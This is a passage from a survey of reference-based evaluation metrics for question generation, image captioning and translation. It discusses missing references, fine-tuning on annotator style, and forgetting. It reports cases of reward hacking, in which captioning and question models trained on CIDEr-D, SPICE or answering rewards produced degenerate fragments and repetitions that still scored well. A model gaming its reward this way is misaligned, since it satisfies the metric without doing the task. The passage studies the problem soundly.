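A question that gets zero for naturalness or answerability gets zero overall. The table gives both scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Writer | SQuAD BLEU / NACo | HotpotQA BLEU / NACo | TED-Ed BLEU / NACo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (fine-tuned) | 19.53 / 73.30 | 14.57 / 42.65 | 13.71 / 79.29 |
| GPT-3.5 (few-shot) | 18.06 / 73.67 | 9.55 / 77.41 | 9.23 / 79.78 |
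| BART with clue words | 31.91 / 69.97 | 34.29 / 62.40 | 13.63 / 75.29 |
| People | 12.78 / 74.01 | 14.80 / 84.97 | 14.78 / 84.67 |
| People with clue words | 27.43 / 74.21 | 32.56 / 79.16 | 26.40 / 83.00 |
| Original references | 100 / 75.09 | 100 / 75.32 | 100 / 82.85 |

On SQuAD, people score lower on BLEU than either model. Seeing the clue words more than doubles their BLEU, from 12.78 to 27.43, but their NACo hardly changes. The extra 15 points come from knowing which words the first annotator used, much as EduProbe's long prompts raised the teachers' BLEU. The clue words also raise BART's BLEU to the highest of any writer on SQuAD, but its NACo is then the lowest.

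Human-written questions score clearly below the fine-tuned model's only on SQuAD. They are level on HotpotQA and a point ahead on TED-Ed. Only NACo supports the claim that quality stayed the same on SQuAD, because Nguyen and colleagues collected human ratings only for HotpotQA. NACo scores vary little on SQuAD and might miss a real difference. They also depend on what GPT-3.5 can answer. One HotpotQA reference asks which of two film directors was older when he died, and it received a lower NACo score because GPT-3.5 failed to work out their ages.

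### Statements that score higher than questions

On HotpotQA, human ratings and BLEU again ranked a fine-tuned model and a prompted one in opposite orders. Three volunteers rated each question from 0 to 2 for naturalness, answerability and complexity. A question could get full marks for complexity only if it needed both passages. Fine-tuned BART got 2.80 out of 6 and GPT-3.5, this time prompted with no examples, got 4.60, but BART's BLEU score was 14.57 and GPT-3.5's was 9.46. GPT-3.5's advantage in the human ratings came almost entirely from naturalness (1.92 against 1.10) and answerability (1.62 against 0.74). It was barely ahead on complexity because it usually wrote questions that needed only one passage.

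The new human questions got 5.45 from the raters, almost twice BART's total, but their BLEU was only 0.23 points higher than BART's. Missing references can explain why the human questions scored so low, but not why BART scored as high as it did, because many of its outputs weren't acceptable questions. For example, in a passage about the song "I Will Not Say Goodbye", the answer was the name of a talent contest that one of the song's writers had won. BART produced a statement about who wrote the song, and this statement had a higher BERTScore (54.48) than the new human question (49.37).

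Nguyen and colleagues tested this fault by scoring four groups of candidates against the original HotpotQA references. GPT-3.5 wrote the single-passage questions and the statements, and the researchers checked both by hand.

| Candidates | ROUGE-L | NACo |
|---|---|---|
| New human questions | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Questions that need only one passage | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Statements built from the clue words | 0.40 | 0.21 |
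| Random questions from the training set | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The statements ranked highest on all five reference-based scores in the study, including BLEU and BERTScore. The test is deliberately harsh, since ordinary systems don't receive the clue words. But BART learned to predict many of these words when it was fine-tuned on HotpotQA, and it often produced statements of this kind.

Adding more references wouldn't correct this error. A statement that shares most of its words with one valid question has a high $S_Y$ as well as a high $S_R$, so it would still score well even if the benchmark recorded every acceptable question. The coverage view is about good outputs that score too low, but on HotpotQA bad outputs also score too high.

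Scores that use no reference have problems too. RQUGE, which checks whether a question-answering program can answer the question, was 0.84 for the single-passage questions and 0.77 for the new human ones, apparently because the single-passage questions are easier to answer. NACo's correlation with the raters' totals was 0.68 with GPT-3.5 and 0.80 with GPT-4o, against 0.25 for BLEU and 0.38 for BERTScore. The comparison favours NACo, because the raters marked the same three properties that it measures. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also asked people to choose between the questions in 20 pairs on which NACo and BERTScore disagreed. People agreed with NACo on 12 pairs, a result at least that good would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

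### When a match is informative

A low match score can mean that an output is bad or only that it differs from the reference. The score is most useful when the task leaves little freedom of wording. We can roughly gauge that freedom by how closely a second competent writer matches the first. On SQuAD, a new human question gets a BLEU of 12.78, so a low score is weak evidence of a bad question. When both writers work with the same clue words, a low score is better evidence, though people still get only 27.43.

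Translation researchers can remove most of the freedom in wording by having an editor correct a system's own output and using the corrected version as the reference. The editor changes only what is unacceptable, so "every ngram mismatch indicates an error" (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024, *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*). But each system then needs its own set of references.

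Question datasets also differ in how much freedom of wording they allow. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared two of them in *Selecting Better Samples from Pre-trained LLMs*. For SQuAD, they used a single sentence as the context, and the answer is a phrase copied from it. For Fairytale QA, the context is one or more paragraphs, and the answer may be in new words. They prompted GPT-3 to write five questions for each answer, then tried several rules for picking the best. One rule picked the question that shared the largest proportion of its three-word sequences with the context. This raised the average human rating on SQuAD from 0.857 to 0.885, on a scale with a maximum of 1, but lowered it on Fairytale QA from 0.875 to 0.838.

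This rule compares questions with the context, not with a reference, but the result suggests where matching will work. A good question about one SQuAD sentence can reuse most of that sentence, while a good question about a story often expresses an idea in words the story doesn't contain. Two people are less likely to choose the same words in that case.

Wording matters much less if the aim is only to catch irrelevant questions. Every reference-based score in Nguyen and colleagues' test ranked the random questions last by a wide margin. A single reference can also help a judge model, which can treat it as an example rather than count shared words. When Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate the questions directly, showing it the reference raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.63 to 0.74. Claude 3 Haiku's correlation rose only from 0.48 to 0.52.

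### References that are no better than the outputs

The few references are also not always the best questions. In Nguyen and colleagues' HotpotQA ratings, the original references got 5.14 out of 6, less than the new human questions. Yuan and colleagues found references that were no better than questions from a prompted model, GPT-3. For 50 passages each from SQuAD and Fairytale QA, three people rated the reference, five sampled GPT-3 questions and a sixth that GPT-3 wrote by always choosing the most likely next word. On SQuAD, the references had an average overall rating of 0.870 and the samples 0.857. On Fairytale QA, the samples were ahead, 0.875 to 0.867, and had higher ratings on all seven specific properties, which included clarity, relevance and answerability.

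These gaps are tiny. There were only 50 references per dataset, and all three raters gave the same overall mark in 48.5% of cases. The ratings give no reason to treat the references as the standard GPT-3 should approach, though they don't show that the references are worse than GPT-3's questions.

Much of a question's score also depends on luck. When GPT-3 generates five SQuAD questions from the same instruction, always picking the one closest to the reference gives an average BLEU of 0.496, while always picking the furthest gives 0.225.

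Scores and ratings can disagree even when all the questions come from a single model without fine-tuning on the benchmark. On Fairytale QA, one of Yuan and colleagues' rules picked the question from which GPT-3 could best recover the intended answer, and another picked the question that GPT-3 rated highest on average. The first rule scored higher on ROUGE-L, 0.434 to 0.406, but human raters preferred the second, 0.895 to 0.862. The comparison used few passages, so it is only weak evidence that disagreement can arise without fine-tuning.

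Prompted models don't always score lower than fine-tuned ones on match-based metrics. Yuan and colleagues report a BLEU of 0.372 for GPT-3 on SQuAD, against 0.254 for the best fine-tuned model they list. However, they took the fine-tuned models' figures from earlier papers, and the later GPT-3.5 scored only about half as high in Nguyen and colleagues' study, so the BLEU calculations may not be comparable. On Fairytale QA, where wording is freer, a fine-tuned BART scored higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE-L, at 0.527 against 0.424.

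### Adding references

If missing references cause the disagreement, adding more should reduce it. Translation researchers have tested this most, with mixed results. Zouhar and Bojar used four human translations of an English–Czech test set, plus edited versions of those translations. As they added references, the scores agreed better with raters on individual items, up to about seven references, and then agreement levelled off.

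Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found little benefit at the system level from adding a second reference. They compared BLEU's ranking of 22 English-to-German systems with the raters' ranking. The Kendall correlation was 0.72 with the standard reference, 0.76 with a second professional translation instead, and 0.75 with both.

A different kind of reference helped more. Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to paraphrase the standard translation as much as they could without changing its meaning. This paraphrase alone gave a correlation of 0.79, but combining it with the standard translation, the second translation and a paraphrase of the second brought the correlation back down to 0.75.

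Their explanation is that translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the source, so a second translation resembles the source in the same way as the first. Many of a system's matches with these references are then stock phrases. The winning system's most frequent four-token match with the standard reference was the German for ", he said." With the paraphrased reference, its most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia", which carries more of the meaning. When all the references are pooled, matches on stock phrases count again.

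The same paper has a reversal much like those for questions and captions. Raters scored three systems at 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8 out of 100. The two higher-rated systems had used extra German text to make their output more natural. With the standard reference, the three systems' BLEU scores were 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, so the lowest-rated system scored highest. With the paraphrase, the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, which matches the raters' order. Gaps of 0.2 are too small to show that this order is reliable, but it is clearer that the lowest-rated system lost its lead of up to 4.8 points. When Freitag and colleagues used the best-rated of all four references for each sentence, the lowest-rated system still scored above one of the other two, 27.2 to 25.8.

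The paraphrase did this even though raters judged it less accurate than the standard translation, 81.8 to 85.3. Zouhar and Bojar also found that the best translation isn't always the best reference. Their worst translations made the worst references, but scores based on the most expert translations, by translation scholars, agreed slightly less with raters than scores based on an ordinary professional set. Zouhar and Bojar think this is because the scholars restructured more sentences. Restructuring helped in Freitag and colleagues' study. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Restructuring can remove a bias that favours one kind of system, but it can also leave fewer matches for comparing two translations of a single sentence.

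To find out why extra references help so little, Bawden and colleagues counted how often adding paraphrases changed which of two translations BLEU scored higher. Two English speakers wrote five paraphrases for each of 500 reference translations, making them as different from one another as possible. The added references corrected 8.30% of comparisons but made another 6.46% wrong. Both good and bad translations can match phrases in each paraphrase, so the new errors cancel most of the gain.

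The most encouraging result for questions comes from Oh, Go and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References*. They had ChatGPT write 20 paraphrases of each reference and scored each generated question against the version it matched best. BLEU's correlation with human acceptance of single questions rose from 0.20 to 0.36, and BERTScore's from 0.36 to 0.40. Most of the gain came from the first five or so paraphrases. In one example, a system generated "What is the definition of sustainable energy?" where the reference was "What does it mean if energy is sustainable?" The generated question's BLEU score rose from 0 to 1 because one of the paraphrases was identical to it.

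Scores also rose for bad questions, but by less. BLEU rose by an average of 0.227 for questions that all the annotators had accepted and by 0.035 for questions they had all rejected. METEOR rose almost equally for the two groups, by 0.103 and 0.094. Oh and colleagues' references were also machine-written questions that annotators had accepted, so they may have been closer to the tested outputs than a benchmark's human-written questions would be.

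Nguyen and colleagues saw much smaller gains from the same idea on HotpotQA. They used Tang and colleagues' method to add nine GPT-3.5 rewrites of each reference. BLEU's correlation with the raters' total rose from 0.25 to 0.27, ROUGE-L's from 0.27 to 0.34 and BERTScore's from 0.38 to 0.44. BLEU's correlation with naturalness rose only from 0.08 to 0.09, as one would expect if part of the problem is that statements match the references well.

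A rewrite also changes the words of a question but keeps its facts. In the example about the song, the original question described the contest as the one that first brought the singer national attention, while the new human question identified it by its year, 1988. No faithful paraphrase of the original would supply the year. To cover such questions, people would have to write new references from the passage. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether adding their new human questions to the references would improve the scores. They also report only correlations for the enlarged set, so we don't know whether GPT-3.5 would have overtaken BART.

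COCO's 40 independently written captions per image can be used to test this view, though on human captions rather than prompted models. In the 2015 challenge, using 40 references instead of five moved the human captions up only two places on CIDEr. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014) describes a captioning system that was scored on seven metrics, each with five references and with 40. The system equalled or beat people on 12 of these 14 results, including at least five of the seven with 40 references.

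CIDEr's formula partly explains why the extra captions helped so little. It averages the similarity to all the references, so an unusual but accurate caption that closely matches one of them still gets a low score if it differs from the other 39. Adding references gives a better estimate of what people typically write, but doesn't help captions that differ from that. Tang and colleagues compared taking the best match with taking the mean on Chinese-to-English translation. The best match raised the average item-level correlation of six scores by 0.029, and the mean lowered it by 0.011. On image captions, taking the best match improved how well the scores ranked pairs of machine-written captions, but it didn't help BERTScore distinguish human captions from machine-written ones.

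Many references may be needed when both the wording and the content of a question are open. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) studies questions that challenge an argument, such as whether a quoted expert might be biased. The researchers started with about 22 references per text and labelled each as useful, unhelpful or invalid. If the judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found a reference that asked for the same information as a new question, the new question received that reference's label. A question can therefore lose credit for resembling a bad reference, which isn't possible with ordinary matching.

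Even so, close to 35% of new questions matched no reference, although one of the two models tested, Llama-3-70B, had written some of the references. Most of the unmatched questions were poor, but some were useful. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the system that won a competition on the same data. The team chose not to steer the system towards questions that the scorer could match, because they expected to lose good questions.

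Calvo Figueras and Agerri then added the competition's hand-labelled entries, which brought the average to 68.64 references per text. The judge model's agreement with human labels rose from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.41, and a simpler method that compares sentence vectors reached 0.48. The human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.54.

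## The view that fine-tuning teaches the style of the references

A fine-tuned model may also score well because it has learned how a benchmark's annotators write. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, giving BART the annotator's clue words raised its BLEU score on SQuAD without improving its questions. A model trained on tens of thousands of references can learn to predict some of those words, which gives it a scoring advantage over a prompted model even if its questions or captions are no better.

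A model can overfit to the references by picking up conventions that the training and test references share, such as their length, stock phrases and omissions. It can also overfit when developers train it on the score itself, because it then learns whatever raises the score, whether or not an annotator would write that way.

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by testing a model on items it hasn't seen. A model that had memorised its training captions would do well on those images and badly on new ones. Learning the annotators' conventions produces no such gap, because the same pool of people wrote the test references under the same instructions. Chen and colleagues kept COCO's test captions private to reduce the risk of overfitting. But a captioner can still learn the habits that the instructions gave annotators, who were told to write at least eight words, use no proper names,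 and leave out unimportant details and anything a person in the picture might be saying. These habits will help it just as much on the hidden captions as on the training ones, so detecting their effect requires references by other writers, or human raters.

### Learning from the annotators' words

Fine-tuning normally minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a reference with the words $w_1^*,\dots,w_T^*$, the loss is

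$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(w_t^*\mid w_1^*,\dots,w_{t-1}^*\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and the probabilities also depend on the image or passage. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word the annotator wrote, given the words before it. It makes no distinction between a synonym and a mistake: probability spent on either is probability taken from the annotator's word.

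Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability equal to how often annotators choose it. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions*, note that annotators usually call a German shepherd just a dog. Suppose 80% of them do and 20% name the breed. A perfectly trained model would give "dog" a probability of 0.8 and the breed 0.2. But captioning models often use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word at each step. With it, this model would write "dog" every time, so its captions would be more uniform than the references it learned from.

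Kornblith and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests how much these habits are worth. They took a captioner trained only on images and text from the web, which had a CIDEr score of 21.8 on COCO (multiplied by 100, as are all the scores below). They then combined its probabilities with those of a separate language model whose prompt contained 20 COCO captions. For a caption $x$ and image $y$, the combined system looks for a high value of

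$$q(x)\,\frac{p(x\mid y)^{\alpha}}{p(x)^{\beta}}$$

Here $q$ is the language model's probability for the caption, and the fraction measures how strongly the captioner associates the caption with the image. CIDEr rose to 57.4. The language model was not given the images, so it could contribute only writing style and information about what captions usually mention. Some of the gain is probably a real improvement, because the text attached to web images often makes a poor caption.

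The same pattern is clearer in the LLaVA models. *Personalizing Multimodal Large Language Models for Image Captioning* compares the zero-shot models with several versions trained on COCO. In one version, the researchers froze the whole model and trained only 48 vectors that replace the written prompt.

| Training on COCO | LLaVA-1.5 CIDEr | LLaVA-1.6 CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 53.9 | 16.4 |
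| 48 prompt vectors | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 111.4 | 112.3 |

The 48 vectors alone produce 74% of the gain from full fine-tuning for LLaVA-1.5 and 87% for LLaVA-1.6. The models can hardly have learned to recognise new things from these vectors, so most of the gain must come from writing differently. LLaVA-1.6 scores far lower before fine-tuning because it writes longer captions, although it also invents more details.

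The study includes a smaller captioner trained from scratch on COCO. It scores 126.2 on COCO, 72 points above zero-shot LLaVA-1.5. Its lead shrinks to 15 points on nocaps and 14 on CC3M, and it falls behind on VizWiz (35.7 to 41.1) and on TextCaps, whose pictures contain text (34.3 to 43.5). One would expect this pattern if much of the lead on COCO came from COCO's conventions. But the other datasets differ from COCO in their pictures as well as their caption writers, so unfamiliar objects may also explain part of the loss.

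### Training on the score itself

During cross-entropy training, the model always continues from the annotator's words, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead it into sentences unlike any it has trained on. Cross-entropy training also optimises the probability of the reference, which is not the quantity evaluators report. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method that deals with both problems.

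The method starts from a captioner that has already had cross-entropy training. For each training image, the captioner writes one caption $\hat w$ by greedy decoding, which is what it would normally output, and another, $w^s$, by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. The reward $r$ is each caption's CIDEr-D score against the image's references. If the random caption scores higher than the normal one, training makes it more probable, and if it scores lower, less probable:

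$$\nabla_\theta L\approx-\big(r(w^s)-r(\hat w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w^s)$$

The method is called "self-critical" because it uses the model's own normal output as the standard to beat. It became routine in captioning, and *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) describes a system that still used a variant with CIDEr as the reward.

Rennie and colleagues tried each of four scores as the reward. The first row of the table gives one captioner's scores on COCO test images after cross-entropy training alone. The other rows give the change in points after training on each reward.

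| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each score rises most when the captioner is trained on that score. Training on CIDEr raises all four, which suggests that the captions improved in some respects. Training on METEOR raises METEOR by 1.8 points but lowers the other three. Someone who looked only at METEOR would have seen progress, even on unseen test images, because the same formula is used to score those captions.

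In early runs, most of the gains came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", which exploited CIDEr-D despite its penalties designed to prevent gaming. Rennie and colleagues solved this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, so that a caption that stopped halfway scored much lower.

But people can prefer captions from a model trained on match-based scores to those from one trained only with cross-entropy. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained one captioner in three ways and had three raters judge each caption for 492 COCO images. After cross-entropy training alone, 38% of the captions were at least "okay". The share was significantly higher after training on a mixture of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, and also after training on the sum of CIDEr and SPICE. SPICE breaks captions down into objects,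 attributes and relations and compares those with the references'. Raters judged 87% of a sample of COCO's human captions at least "okay", far more than for any of the captioners.

The ranking also reversed for the two reward-trained captioners. The one trained on the mixture scored higher on CIDEr, METEOR, ROUGE-L and every version of BLEU, but raters accepted 4 percentage points more of the captions from the one trained on CIDEr and SPICE. The two differ only in their reward, so model size and pretraining can't explain the reversal. The most likely explanation is that the mixture rewarded matching words, while the CIDEr and SPICE reward gave more credit for getting the scene right.

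SPICE on its own was a bad reward. It produced captions such as "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street", which kept repeating itself up to the length limit. Yet SPICE ranks human captions above machine ones, which the older scores fail to do. Liu and colleagues conclude that a score should be high for captions that people like and for no others. SPICE meets the first requirement but not the second. Ordinary evaluation can miss this flaw because systems that haven't trained on SPICE rarely write captions that expose it.

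### Questions written for a reward

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, found the same problem with rewards that use no reference. They trained a question generator on SQuAD in the ordinary way, then trained it further on various rewards. These included how well a question-answering program answered the question and how probable the question was under a language model, which was used to measure fluency. Another reward was based on whether a discriminator, a model trained to tell generated questions from human ones, classified the question as human.

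The versions generally scored higher on the rewards they were trained for. Hosking and Riedel then had three people rate questions generated by two of the versions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Version | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Answering and language-model rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| The same rewards plus an updated discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human-written references | 4.67 | 4.72 |

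One passage names John and Charles Wesley, both Anglicans, as founders of the United Methodist Church. Trained with only the answering reward, the generator wrote "who in anglicans ?", which leads the answering program to the right words but isn't a proper question. Trained with only the language-model reward, it kept repeating a phrase about the writings of the church's founders. Across all rated questions, the answering score correlated with relevance at 0.44 and the language-model score with fluency at 0.36. Both scores distinguished the worst questions from the rest, but not the middling ones from the good ones.

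BLEU wasn't one of the rewards, and it fell in all six versions, by 1.8 to 4.5 points. The study shows that optimising a plausible score can make questions worse, and that a score left out of the training can reveal this. It doesn't explain why BLEU favours fine-tuned models, because here BLEU moved in the same direction as the ratings.

### Common words and missing details

Training on CIDEr also narrows a captioner's vocabulary. In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) counted the different words that captioners used for COCO's 5,000 test images. A captioner built on the Transformer, the standard neural network design for text, used 935 after cross-entropy training alone and 753 after CIDEr training. The counts for two older designs fell from 689 to 445 and from 878 to 577. In one example,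 the CIDEr-trained Transformer gave four different pictures the same caption.

Honda and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which can reward a captioner only for captions it samples. Because the captioner seldom samples rare words, the rewards go mostly to common words. These become more probable, which makes rare words even less likely to be sampled.

It is still odd that a CIDEr reward has this effect, because CIDEr gives rare words more weight. *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting* (2022) suggests that this happens partly because all the references for an image get equal weight, which favours words that match every one of them. Its method gives distinctive references more weight. When Honda and colleagues ran that method on the Transformer, the vocabulary grew from 753 words to 837 and CIDEr rose slightly, from 127.7 to 128.2. A high CIDEr score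 therefore doesn't require a small vocabulary.

Generic output does have an advantage under word matching, however, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose $m$ of a caption's $n$ words match a reference, so that its one-word precision is $m/n$. Adding a word that has a probability $q$ of matching changes the expected precision to $(m+q)/(n+1)$, and

$$\frac{m+q}{n+1}>\frac{m}{n}\quad\text{only if}\quad q>\frac{m}{n}$$

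The extra word has to be a safer bet than the average word already in the caption. BLEU counts a match if any reference contains the word. If each of $k$ references mentions a detail independently with probability $p$, then

$$q=1-(1-p)^k$$

If 7 of a caption's 10 words match the references, its precision is 0.700 before we add a correct one-word detail that one annotator in five would mention.

| References | Chance that the detail matches | Expected precision with the detail |
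|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.655 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.697 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.726 |

Leaving the detail out gives the better expected score with up to five references, and including it gives the better score with six or more. The brevity penalty doesn't change this once the captions are as long as the references. The rainbow in the fire hydrant picture, which the machine captions left out, may be such a detail.

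The calculation holds the other seven matches fixed as references are added, although they would increase. Chen and colleagues report that the one-word BLEU of human captions rises from 0.663 with five references to 0.880 with 40, so an added word must be more likely to match to improve the score. More references still favour detail. At those two scores, a word is worth adding if about 20% of annotators would use it with five references, but only about 5% with 40. The threshold is also higher for a system that already matches well. Liu and colleagues' mixture-trained captioner had a one-word BLEU of 0.754 with five references, so a detail is worth adding only if about a quarter of annotators would mention it.

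Assuming independence is also a simplification, though Chen and colleagues make the same assumption in a model of how people choose words for captions, and the model fits their data fairly well. A detail in the middle of a stock phrase can also break up longer n-grams that would have matched. Under CIDEr's averaging, extra references wouldn't raise the detail's score, because the detail would still match only about a fifth of them.

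A method from 2015 captions a new image by choosing a safe caption from similar ones. It finds the 90 most similar training images, collects their captions and outputs the one that shares the most n-grams with the rest. According to *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015), the aim is to find a caption that could describe many similar images. Copying a caption from the single most similar image works badly. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (2015) reports that the "consensus" captions perform well, but people still preferred a system that wrote new ones.

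Making captions more specific can sharply lower their CIDEr score. Kornblith and colleagues made a COCO-trained captioner favour words that were more likely with the image than without it. "Car" became "station wagon" and "birds" became "crested cranes". CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, found the right image from its caption 44.6% of the time, up from 26.5%, while CIDEr fell from 126.1 to 78.6. The captions also became less grammatical, so part of the drop in CIDEr was deserved.

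Honda and colleagues used human raters to test whether a lower CIDEr score meant worse captions. They retrained only the last layer of the CIDEr-trained Transformer, in one pass over the reference captions, with extra weight on words to which the model had assigned low probability. Its vocabulary grew to 1,776 words and its CIDEr fell from 127.7 to 103.1, with almost no change in average caption length. Five people rated the captions for each of 50 images. They rated the new captions more specific than the old ones, with a score of 3.34 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. Correctness (4.45 against 4.42) and fluency (4.84 against 4.83) were almost the same.

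So a captioner can lose almost 25 CIDEr points without getting noticeably worse, at least on 50 images. Retraining on the annotators' own captions moved the captioner towards their vocabulary and away from the vocabulary that scored best, so the two forms of reference overfitting can pull in opposite directions. Specific captions don't have to score low. Another method in the same test reached a CIDEr of 129.1, and raters also found its captions more specific than the original ones, though by less (3.18).

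### When the style is part of the task

Match-based scores can also fail to check style, which is surprising if a fine-tuned model scores well because it has learned the references' style. Berger, Abend and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time*, used FlickrStyle, a dataset in which annotators rewrote plain photo captions to make them humorous or romantic. They compared earlier systems built to write such captions with BLIP, an ordinary captioner, and with a version that rewrote BLIP's captions in the required style.

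| System | Humorous CIDEr | Humorous BLEU-1 | Romantic CIDEr | Romantic BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TridentCap (earlier stylised system) | 56.6 | 30.6 | 60.4 | 31.9 |
| BLIP (plain) | 73.9 | 29.6 | 72.0 | 28.5 |
| BLIP, rewritten | 72.0 | 33.7 | 74.6 | 35.1 |

On CIDEr, plain BLIP beat TridentCap, the best earlier system, by 17 points on humorous captions and 12 on romantic ones, though Berger and colleagues say it "clearly does not generate stylized captions". It also beat the rewritten captions on humor. But BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, ranked the rewritten captions first for both styles. Berger and colleagues couldn't tell from the scores whether those captions were in style, so they asked people to compare them with captions from CapDec, another earlier system. People found the rewritten ones significantly more humorous and more romantic.

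The arithmetic of added words helps to explain the result. Two annotators who describe a dog on a beach will probably both write "dog" and "beach", but they are unlikely to make the same joke. A joke therefore has a very small $p$, and attempting one adds little to a captioner's score. Fine-tuning on the references raises the score by teaching habits that make words predictable, such as sentence length and standard phrases. A style that can be worded in many ways adds little, even when the task is to write in that style.

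Defenders of match-based scores can reply that users sometimes need a house style. A publisher may want every caption to be one short sentence, and a teacher may want questions in the form used in the exam. Output that breaks such a rule is poor, however well written it is. COCO's concise style can also keep errors out. In one example from *Personalizing Multimodal Large Language Models for Image Captioning*, zero-shot LLaVA's caption for a photograph of a wine bottle included a vintage year that the picture doesn't show. The version with trained prompt vectors gave only the name on the label.

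The reply holds when the people who will use the output want the references' convention and the evaluators have told both the prompted model and the raters about it. COCO's annotators had a list of rules, but LLaVA was told only to "Briefly caption the image", so its low CIDEr score partly reflects rules it was never given. The judges in the 2025 SciCap challenge preferred GPT-4o's captions, which shows that readers don't always want the style of the references.

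Even where a house style matters, a match-based score also rewards choices that no rule covers. An editor can ask for ten words and no proper names, but would probably not insist that a caption describe a fire hydrant as "spraying" rather than "spewing".

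## The view that fine-tuning suppresses pretrained abilities

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could already do. A model pretrained on images and text from the web may be able to name the Eiffel Tower or a make of car. COCO's annotators rarely named landmarks or brands, so a model fine-tuned on their captions learns to write "a tower" or "a car". Readers who want the name may prefer the caption the model wrote before fine-tuning, but a score based on COCO references won't reflect the loss.

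Training on new data can damage a network's earlier knowledge or skills, a problem researchers have studied since 1989 and call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network stores everything in the same weights, so changes that make one kind of output more likely can disturb the rest of what it has learned.

### Erased or only unexpressed

A model that stops writing "Eiffel Tower" after fine-tuning may have lost the link between the picture and the name, or it may still have the link but give "a tower" a higher probability. The caption is the same in both cases. A different prompt or a little more training can bring the name back if the link remains, but otherwise the model would have to relearn the link.

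*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) formally defines the case in which a model retains an ability but does not express it. Forgetting is spurious if a model does worse on an old task after training on a new one, but some transformation of the model restores its old performance. Taken literally, this definition would cover all forgetting, because reteaching the old facts is also a transformation. The paper's experiment rules out reteaching by using recovery data that contain none of the tested facts.

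Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on an artificial grammar that has several equivalent ways of writing each symbol, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of those forms. The model soon stopped writing the missing forms, but when they appeared in its input, it kept treating them as equivalent to the others for orders of magnitude more training steps.

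The two effects also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Steps that all push a weight the same way move it by about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. Random steps partly cancel and move it by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

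Across three learning rates, the time it took for the output to change was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time it took for the internal representations to decay was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time before a model stops writing something, but quadruples the time before it loses the underlying knowledge.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal handling of French deteriorated only after about 100. The model recovered its French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards.

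Both kinds of forgetting can occur together. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on invented biographies, then only on biographies of new people. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned although the model never saw them again, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shared shift of all the old representations towards the new answers, and subtracting this shift removed the collapse. The slow decline came from accumulating changes to individual facts.

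Fine-tuning on COCO also narrows what a model writes, so one would expect names to disappear from its captions before it loses the ability to recognise things. But captioners often train for thousands of steps, and the 100-step mark applies to one small model, so these experiments can't show which kind of forgetting a particular captioner has had.

### Captions that name what they show

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Generic*, measured the loss of names in captions. They asked ChatGPT for the names of well-known landmarks, brands, foods and film characters, and kept 240 as keywords. They then collected 1,424 pictures of these subjects from the web, and annotators who knew the keyword wrote three captions for each picture. More than 95% of the captions in this dataset, KnowCap, contain a keyword, while COCO's captions contain almost none. The researchers scored models by recognition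 accuracy, the share of a model's captions that contain a valid keyword.

They tested three pretrained models, OFA, BLIP and GIT, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO. They also fine-tuned each with their own method, K-Replay, which mixes in examples from pretraining. Its loss has three parts:

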